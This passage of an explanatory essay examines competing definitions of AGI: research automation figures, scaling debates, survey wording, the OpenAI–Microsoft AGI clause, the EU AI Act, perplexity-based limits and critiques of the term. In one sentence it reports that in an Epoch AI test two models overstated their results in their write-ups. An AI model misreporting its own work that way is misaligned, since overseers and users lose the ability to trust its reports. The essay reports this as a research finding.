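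A laboratory that takes "economically valuable work" to mean office work does not have to build a system that can do physical work. This would save it years, but its definition would exclude much of what nurses and plumbers do.

### Automating AI research

The superhuman definition leaves the most gaps to close, because a system has to match or beat the top experts in nearly every field. Training on human work also works less well at that level, since there are few examples of work better than the best people's. Goldfeder and colleagues mention ways round this, such as having programs improve by playing against themselves, but those need a clear objective, which many fields don't have. Closing the gaps one field at a time would take a very long time, so the natural plan is to build AI that does AI research and then have it close the remaining gaps.

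In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the speed of the rise is probably more informative than the exact share.

OpenAI measured completed tasks instead. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise could come from people learning what the agents are good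 at. Staff may also give better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

The superhuman plan depends most on invention, which the research group Epoch AI tested in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

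These results are compatible because researchers spend much of their week running experiments and fixing code, and AI can take over a good deal of that before it can produce an important new idea. But the remaining work limits how much faster research can go. If research steps have to happen one after another and AI does 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% still takes as long as before, so research goes only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast.

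An automated researcher would also need its managers to decide what the research is for. It would work on memory if they told it to raise the ten-ability score, but it might start with physics or law if they told it to beat experts at everything.

### Will scaling up current methods produce AGI?

People often argue over this question as if it had one answer. Under four definitions it becomes four questions.

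| Definition | What the question becomes | Answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose reading | Will larger models handle a very wide range of tasks? | Yes, they already do |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Will larger models get full marks for everything, including remembering new experiences? | Probably not through size alone; possibly, if notes and files count as memory |
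| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Will larger models learn any human skill with as little practice as a person needs? | Encouraging results in small games, unknown elsewhere |
| Superhuman reading | Will larger models match or beat top experts at nearly everything? | Unknown |

One person could give all four answers without contradicting themselves, and two people who agree on every row could still give opposite answers to the original question.

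"Current methods" also needs a definition. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) took the phrase to mean known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", and admitted that this wasn't precise. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer and have given them tools, notes and ways to summarise a long conversation. It is debatable whether any of this was qualitatively new. If AGI means superhuman AI, a scaled-up model might itself invent the method that finally works, in which case both scaling and a new idea could be said to have produced AGI.

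### What the AAAI survey asked

The best-known evidence on the question is the survey in the March 2025 AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. AAAI surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students.

The published statement of the result doesn't define AGI, and journalists defined it in different ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described AGI as the point at which machines can learn at least as effectively as humans, which is close to Chollet's definition. Landymore, in Futurism, described it as general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. These definitions roughly match the second and third rows of the table, and a respondent could reasonably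 have given a different answer under each. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* noted that the field had no formal definition or agreed test.

Live Science also changed the other half of the question, from "current AI approaches" to large language models. It reported the figure as 76% of all 475 people, although respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the figure was 76% of roughly 150 to 260 people.

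The wording of a related survey result is also unclear. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that most members thought neural networks would need a lot of symbolic AI, the older kind that uses explicit rules and facts. In the survey, 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It's hard to know what "half" would mean. A language model that writes and runs a program is using a symbolic system, so some people might say that Astra already meets the requirement, while others would call it a neural network with a tool.

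The survey is best read as a record of opinion in early 2025, when progress seemed to be slowing. Live Science mentioned that GPT-5 had still not appeared, and quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, calling gains since GPT-4 "incremental and expensive". OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Astra a year later, and the gains since then have been large. They don't prove the 76% wrong, because the models that improved so much were trained to reason, which Live Science treated as an alternative to scaling. A respondent who meant that larger models alone wouldn't be enough may well have been right.

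New scores would not persuade everyone, either. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that to get near AGI, models must "truly understand, not just predict". Someone who holds that view can still ask whether a system understands, however well it performs.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to find out how much of an argument is about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement in other terms. Whatever disagreement they can still state is the real one, and if there is none, the dispute was only verbal.

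Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel in the sense that he is first north of it, then east, south and west, but not in the sense of passing its side and then its back. People who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they describe what happens without using "go round".

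The same test applies to the argument over scaling. Suppose an optimist believes scaling will produce AGI, and a sceptic denies it. They agree to drop the term, along with "human-level", "general" and "truly understand", which could reintroduce the ambiguity. The optimist now says larger models with better harnesses will soon handle nearly any request a person can type. The sceptic agrees, and explains that their objection was that these models don't learn on the job. If the optimist accepts that too, they disagreed only about what "AGI" means.

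Disputes over whether Astra or the models of 2023 "were AGI" mostly disappear in this way. But the optimist may reply that a model with good notes does learn on the job, or soon will. Settling that disagreement requires an experiment, because it is about how machines work.

For example, an employer could give a new hire and two copies of one model the same office job for a year. One copy keeps its weights fixed and relies on notes. The other uses notes too, but its developers update its weights every night. If the copy with fixed weights repeats no more mistakes than the person and remembers as much about clients, then this kind of job doesn't require continual learning in the weights. If only the updated copy keeps up with the person, the job does require it. Even then, the optimist and the sceptic would need to be careful with the phrase "new architecture", because the updated copy could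 have the same network as the other and differ only in how its developers train it.

Other parts of the debate also don't depend on how AGI is defined. LeCun claims that errors build up over long tasks, and Russell, as reported by Live Science, thinks today's networks represent concepts piecemeal, like "a glorified lookup table". Both claims are empirical. Russell's evidence was that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs, and researchers can check whether newer systems have similar weaknesses.

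Experts disagree about facts even when nobody mentions AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the likelihood that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put it at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. The question named a specific achievement, so a proof can settle it in a way that no proof could settle whether AGI had arrived.

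Even if the optimist and the sceptic agree about what every system can do and how to build the next one, they might still disagree about goals, such as whether to spend the money on memory or on mathematics. Neither an experiment nor a definition can settle this, though people often argue about definitions when they really disagree about priorities.

### Irving's drive

Some people who know the field well think definitions have mattered much less than this. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. From a distance the cloud looked like a point, so people could use the word to indicate a direction. Now that AI is close, they can see the separate ideas, and Toner thinks the term has become far less useful.

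Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in June 2026 by comparing AGI to a region with vague borders that people are driving towards. The drivers all know which way to go, so disagreement about where the region begins becomes a problem only when they are nearly there. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes the point with the example of a holiday in New York. Travellers from far away agree to buy plane tickets, and discover only as the trip approaches that some meant the city and others the state, or that they want to see different shows.

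During the years of rapid scaling, people with different definitions of AGI could pursue the same work. Krakauer found that until early 2024, a single ranking captured most of the differences between language models. When better models are better at nearly everything, improving them brings progress towards every definition at once.

The claim that the direction is obvious from far away fits the earlier period less well, so it isn't true in general. In 2002 Voss wanted to build a system with roughly the learning ability of an animal and leave language until later, while a brain modeller would have started with neurons. Both were a long way from any version of AGI, and their approaches already differed.

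Disagreement over the definition is also poor evidence that AGI is near, because people argued over what intelligence means long before any machine could hold a conversation. What systems can do is better evidence, and on that evidence Irving's comparison now supports the case for careful definitions. Astra meets some definitions and fails others, as one would expect of a system near a vague border. Building a system with lasting memory now requires different work from building an expert in every science.

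### Different definitions, similar methods

Companies with different definitions of AGI build much the same thing. Fletcher and Khan quote OpenAI's definition, about outperforming humans at valuable work, and Google's, about being at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Yet both companies train large models to predict text, train them further with rewards, and put them in a software harness. If the definition determined what each company built, Google should be studying human psychology and OpenAI should be building robots for physical jobs such as plumbing.

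Part of the explanation is that the two definitions aren't very different. Both compare AI with people, and both are based on results rather than on how the system learned or works inside, so one broad method can serve both. Goldfeder and colleagues add that shared tools and benchmarks keep companies on the same path, and they think this has slowed progress by discouraging researchers from trying anything else. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* likewise calls for more varied goals and approaches.

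Researchers' methods differ more when their definitions of intelligence do. Wang has spent decades on a reasoning system designed to work with too little knowledge and time. Chollet co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to pursue program synthesis, and LeCun left Meta to start a company that develops world models. None of them defines intelligence by performance on a list of human tasks.

These cases don't prove that the definitions came first. LeCun published a long plan for machines with world models in 2022, four years before he and Goldfeder's group proposed a definition that favours such machines. A researcher who believes in a method has good reason to prefer a definition that makes that method the way forward. A company that has spent billions on language models could likewise prefer a definition of AGI that it expects language models to meet soon.

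## Who sets the definition, and whether to keep the term

For several years, a declaration that OpenAI had built AGI could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 in return for rights to use and sell its technology. Those rights originally covered only what OpenAI built before AGI, so somebody had to decide when AGI had arrived.

### The right to declare AGI

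According to VentureBeat, the six-member board of OpenAI's nonprofit would determine when the company had "attained AGI", using nearly the same definition as OpenAI's charter. Microsoft's licences would not cover any system that met that definition.

If OpenAI's board had declared a new model to be AGI in 2024, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models, but its customers would probably have wanted the new one. The right to declare AGI also gave OpenAI bargaining power, even if OpenAI never made the declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

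The definition was too loose for such an expensive decision. Fortune describes AGI as AI that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a person. A model that matched office workers but couldn't lift a box would meet that definition but might well not meet the charter's.

### A test of $100 billion in profit

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's summary of the same report adds this profit target to a requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. A single hugely profitable product might meet the definition Willison quotes, but under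 The Decoder's version it would also have to be good at most jobs.

The $100 billion figure came from the limit on investors' returns and had nothing to do with what a machine can do, so it isn't a definition of intelligence. If OpenAI had promised those investors half as much, the same system would have become AGI at half the profit. The figure is still a sensible point at which to end the investors' rights, because investors who have received everything they were promised have little claim to more.

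Even this test was open to dispute, because it concerned the "ability" to generate profits. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Microsoft would keep its rights for years if only money already earned counted, but if a forecast was enough, OpenAI could have argued much sooner that it had a system capable of earning the full amount.

### The expert panel of October 2025

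OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to restructure its business. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or give them a definition or test to apply. OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, so without a declaration the panel would have nothing to verify, however capable the models became.

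Microsoft had less to lose after this, because it could now keep using OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not they were AGI. Other terms still depended on the panel or on AGI until a further revision on April 27, 2026.

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
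| Exclusive rights, including sole sale of access for developers through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure | until AGI | ended |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The last row shows how much money could have depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On a hypothetical revenue of $50 billion a year, that share would be $10 billion, so a verdict one year earlier could have saved OpenAI about that much.

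Microsoft also had one reason to want a declaration. The 2025 agreement allowed it to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, it had to keep its models under a limit on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. The limit was far above what the systems of the time used, so it probably mattered little to Microsoft compared with the payments.

### What the 2026 revision did to the clause

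Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the April terms in almost identical posts. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and neither post mentions AGI or the panel.

Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company for its customers, concludes that the "until AGI" clause is gone. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* is more cautious, calling the new wording an "apparent reference" to it. The payments clearly no longer depend on AGI. It is less clear whether Microsoft's access to the research methods still does, because the posts don't mention them, and the panel could in theory still end that access before 2030. Aguilera Briones adds that the companies have not said why they made the change, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the clause unworkable or traded it for something else.

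By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, his opinion had no known effect on the two companies' obligations to each other.

### Breadth and computing power in the EU AI Act

Legislators also need definitions. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines the "general-purpose AI models" it regulates mainly by breadth. They must display "significant generality" and be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Act does not compare them with people. This definition is close to the general-purpose reading of AGI, although the Act doesn't use that term. A law based on the superhuman reading would not yet apply to any existing model.

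The Act adds a stricter tier for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of models in this tier must assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The threshold is a proxy for capability, which the Act judges by whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

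Computing power has a practical advantage over the other measures of AGI because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. If a better method produced the same abilities with a tenth of the computation, a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁴. It would then fall below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations while being just as dangerous. The Act allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold or put a particular model in the stricter tier even if it is below the threshold.

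### The Chinese term for both

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can refer to AGI or to general-purpose AI such as today's chatbots. It combines "artificial intelligence" with *tongyong*, which can mean "general" or "for general use".

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some analysts translate the term as AGI and think the government has joined a race to build human-level machines. Others translate it as general-purpose AI and think the government wants versatile software for its factories and offices, which is a much more ordinary industrial policy.

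A set of measures that Beijing's city government issued the next month shows why no single translation works. The government treats large models as an example of the technology, which suggests that the phrase means general-purpose AI. But it also asks researchers to explore new paths towards the technology, including AI with a body, which suggests that the phrase means something that doesn't exist yet. The work the government funds is therefore better evidence of its aims than the phrase is. Chinese writers can avoid the ambiguity by using the English letters AGI, as 吴, TMTPost and Huxiu all did in their headlines about OpenAI.

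### "Super intelligence" in diplomacy

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue, Axios reported. Taken literally, the term means AI more capable than most definitions of AGI require. But the US also announced a channel for AI incidents, which would be useful only if it covered existing systems, so the officials seem to be using a word for future AI to discuss present AI as well.

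American companies have made a similar agreement at home. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's account of a White House accord on "super intelligence", in which laboratories agreed to set safety standards for their systems.

Whether the definition sets a high or low bar affects companies. In a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, OpenAI called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but opposed similar standards for technology far below that level. Rules written for superintelligence in its strict sense would exempt nearly every product now on sale.

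However, companies have started to loosen the strict sense of "superintelligence" too. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks as Microsoft Unveils ‘Humanist AI’* describes a new Microsoft team for "humanist superintelligence" and a Meta research division renamed to emphasise the same goal. If every large laboratory has a superintelligence team, the word could become as vague as AGI, and a rule that relied on it would have the same problem as the old contract.

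### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman used "superintelligence" in its strict sense on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

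Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal omits where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the proposal as it stands, because nobody has the job of deciding whether developers have met the safety condition for raising the limit. It is too harsh on the principle, though, since a limit that rises only after developers meet such a condition can still hold them back.

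OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which contains the same information.

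OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score compares a person with other people, and perplexity has no reference point for human level. The proposed limits concern how far a model exceeds people, whereas perplexity can only show that one model predicts text better than another. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's published chart.

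Perplexity scores from different companies are also hard to compare because their language models can split words into different pieces. Suppose two models each give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/64. The first treats it as one piece and has a perplexity of 64 on it. The second splits it into three pieces, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4. Calculating perplexity per letter would correct this, though thezvi notes that differences in training data also affect the scores.

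A more serious problem is that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over much of that period, the total score of OpenAI's models on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability test roughly doubled. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that improvement.

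Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures, released Anthropic's own, and agreed that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which comes in a later stage. For example, a company that had reached the limit could stop the first stage and spend the rest of its budget on the second. Its model would keep getting better at programming while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

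Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who suggested perplexity as a measure, had already proposed that laboratories combine it with other measurements, which partly addresses Kaplan's objection. The objection is still a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone.

### Gallie's contested concepts

Better measurements might not end the argument over AGI. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested". Calling a country democratic usually praises it as well as describing it. Democracy also has several parts, including elections and equality, and people disagree about which matters most. Two people could agree on every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about how democratic it is, without either being confused.

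Aguilera Briones finds several of these features in the idea of general intelligence. The term expresses approval, the idea has many parts, new cases can change how people understand it, and rival groups know it is contested and use this to their advantage. If the comparison is right, no test result will bring everyone to the same definition.

Gallie also required that the rivals all recognise some original example of the thing, and Aguilera Briones leaves undecided whether AGI meets this condition. In art, admirers of very different paintings may accept the same old masters as examples. No machine is generally agreed to be an AGI, so the obvious example is a human being, but LeCun denies that human intelligence is general. The condition therefore seems to fail, at least for LeCun and his opponents.

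Arguing over a term can be worthwhile when people share an example and disagree about what is valuable in it. *Stop treating 'AGI'…* cites work arguing that disagreement over privacy is useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. When people simply mean different things by a word, Chalmers's advice to drop it works better. The dispute over AGI is some of each. The parties to a contract can agree on whether the comparison group is all adults or all accountants, but whether a mind with superb mathematical ability and no memory deserves to be called intelligent depends partly on what people value in a mind.

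### Dropping AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues argue that the term falsely suggests that researchers share the same aims. They say it also leads to bad experiments, because researchers can count almost any result as progress towards a goal nobody has specified, and no result can count against it.

Their most practical argument concerns what they call "generality debt". Programmers take on technical debt when they put off work that will be harder to do later. Similarly, a developer who promises a general tool can put off deciding what it is for. If a hospital buys a general-purpose assistant and nobody has decided whether it should answer questions about drug doses, probably nobody has tested whether it does so safely, and nurses will learn whether it does only by using it.

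Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals, pursued by different methods and chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. They doubt that better benchmarks are enough. They think even ARC, which Chollet designed partly to encourage new approaches, may become one more contest for the top score.

A defender of AGI as a goal can reply that vague goals are sometimes useful. Goertzel's conferences brought together researchers who had been hiding their projects, and those researchers could learn from one another without a precise definition. Companies that aim at AGI have also produced tools that do thousands of specific jobs, so the large goal has not prevented progress on smaller ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field needs a unifying goal, it could be "supporting and benefiting human beings", though this goal, while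 kinder than AGI, is no easier to test.

This reply doesn't resolve the problem of generality debt, because a company that keeps AGI as its long-term ambition must still give the hospital a list of what its assistant can safely do.

### The charge that AGI is a cover

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, reject the term. They describe it as a vague name for a technology that will supposedly bring endless abundance, and argue that this promise helps technology companies collect private and public money while avoiding responsibility for the results. They say definitions mostly suit the finances or beliefs of whoever offers them, and include the $100 billion test among their examples.

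Hanna and Bender are especially concerned that people will use a future machine as an excuse to neglect problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued that AI's emissions are nothing to worry about because AGI will solve climate change. If he is wrong, the emissions will remain. Hanna and Bender also think such promises helped a ten-year ban on state AI laws pass the US House of Representatives. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to cover up.

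That question is worth asking, but the answer doesn't show whether the speaker is right. Huang's financial interest in OpenAI was a reason to ask for evidence that AGI had arrived, but the evidence could still have supported him. Hanna and Bender also apply the charge to both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the companies from building such machines, and the executives who want to build them, and they criticise both in much the same terms.

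Their argument against the technology has held up less well than their argument about motives. In June 2025 they described chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words from other words. By late 2026, models developed from those chatbots could learn unfamiliar games and formalise long proofs.

Dropping the term "AGI" would probably not stop the behaviour. Several of Hanna and Bender's examples are about AI in general, such as the California governor's suggestion that it could help solve homelessness. Companies could also promise superintelligence instead, and some already do.

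### Replacing AGI with narrower terms

People who find the term AGI too vague can still track progress with narrower terms. Google DeepMind's grid uses levels instead of a yes-or-no test for AGI, and the EU AI Act doesn't use the term at all. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, Altman prefers setting a specific goal with a date to defining AGI. OpenAI's current goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

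A goal like this gives engineers something to work on and everyone else a date to check, but someone still has to decide what counts as an AI researcher. The job includes both running experiments and having original ideas, and a company could reasonably claim success with a system that does only the first. OpenAI has already reported meeting an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", by its own assessment. More specific wording leaves less room for argument, but companies can still judge for themselves whether they have met the goal.

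Using narrower terms in place of AGI can also hide AI's combined effect on jobs. Suppose AI becomes good enough to do bookkeeping one year, translation the next and legal research the year after. Each change affects a fairly small group of workers, who can look for other work. A government that followed the three separately might not notice that the jobs these workers could move to were disappearing too. Someone needs to measure how wide a range of jobs AI can do, even if they call it something other than AGI.

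### Keeping AGI as a threshold

The best case for keeping the term comes from that need. Todd defends a line at human level by arguing that AI able to do nearly everything a person can would change the economy far more than a series of better tools would. A legislator, a trade union and an AI laboratory can all prepare for that without agreeing on the exact date it will arrive or the last few abilities it must have. Many useful thresholds are fuzzy. Parents find it helpful to plan for a child's adulthood, for example, even though nobody can name the day on which the child becomes an adult in every relevant sense.

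The law names a specific day because courts need one. The term AGI causes problems when people use it in the same way, as a threshold. Two of the richest companies in the world made payments depend on AGI, changed who could declare it, and then removed the condition. A poorly defined threshold can also come too late. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI able to design a pandemic virus might arrive before AGI, so a safety law that applied only once AGI arrived could take effect too late to cover it.

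AGI is a reasonable term for a future people want to plan for, provided they say roughly what they mean by it. But it is a poor trigger for payments or legal duties, which need a criterion both sides can check, such as a date, an amount of computing power or a score on a named exam.

### Who wrote the definition, who gains and who may revise it

Anyone who does attach consequences to AGI must also decide whom to trust with the definition. Aguilera Briones proposes a framework for this, which asks five things about any definition:

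- who wrote it;
- who gains or loses from the verdict;
- who certifies that a system has met it;
- whether anyone outside can check the verdict or appeal against it;
- who may revise it, and what they must disclose when they do.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows why the questions need separate answers. At first, OpenAI wrote the definition, stood to gain from a positive verdict and decided whether the definition had been met. The 2025 panel changed who confirmed the verdict, but OpenAI still had a financial interest in the outcome, and the public had no right of appeal. The two companies could revise the terms whenever they both agreed, and did so within six months.

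Governments that borrow a definition don't have that option. Aguilera Briones calls them "definition-takers" and focuses mainly on Latin America, where nineteen countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive 1.12% of global investment in AI. If one of them writes a foreign company's threshold for "general" AI into its law, the company may later change the threshold for reasons of its own. Each country could write its own definition, but it is cheaper to employ people who can examine an imported one, challenge it and refuse a revision.

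The framework also scores definitions on five qualities as high, partial or low. It deliberately gives no total.

| Definition | Can be tested | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear about the standard | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at most cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
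| Google DeepMind's levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | high | high | partial | high | partial |

These scores rest on the judgement of one person, Aguilera Briones, who chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and applied them, and acknowledges this. No particular person proposed the lowest-scoring definition, which Aguilera Briones assembled from common ways of talking about AGI. Supporters of that view might have stated it more carefully.

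Other scores could easily differ if someone else assigned them. The ten-ability definition is rated high for a clear standard, even though it is unclear how a typical graduate would score. Skill-acquisition efficiency is rated high for testability because the ARC games are testable, but Chollet's formula is uncomputable, so someone scoring the formula might well have rated it low.

Aguilera Briones also answers the framework's own questions and discloses that its adoption would help the author's career. The framework lacks a straightforward check, in which several people separately score the same definitions, including some that Aguilera Briones did not choose, and compare their results.
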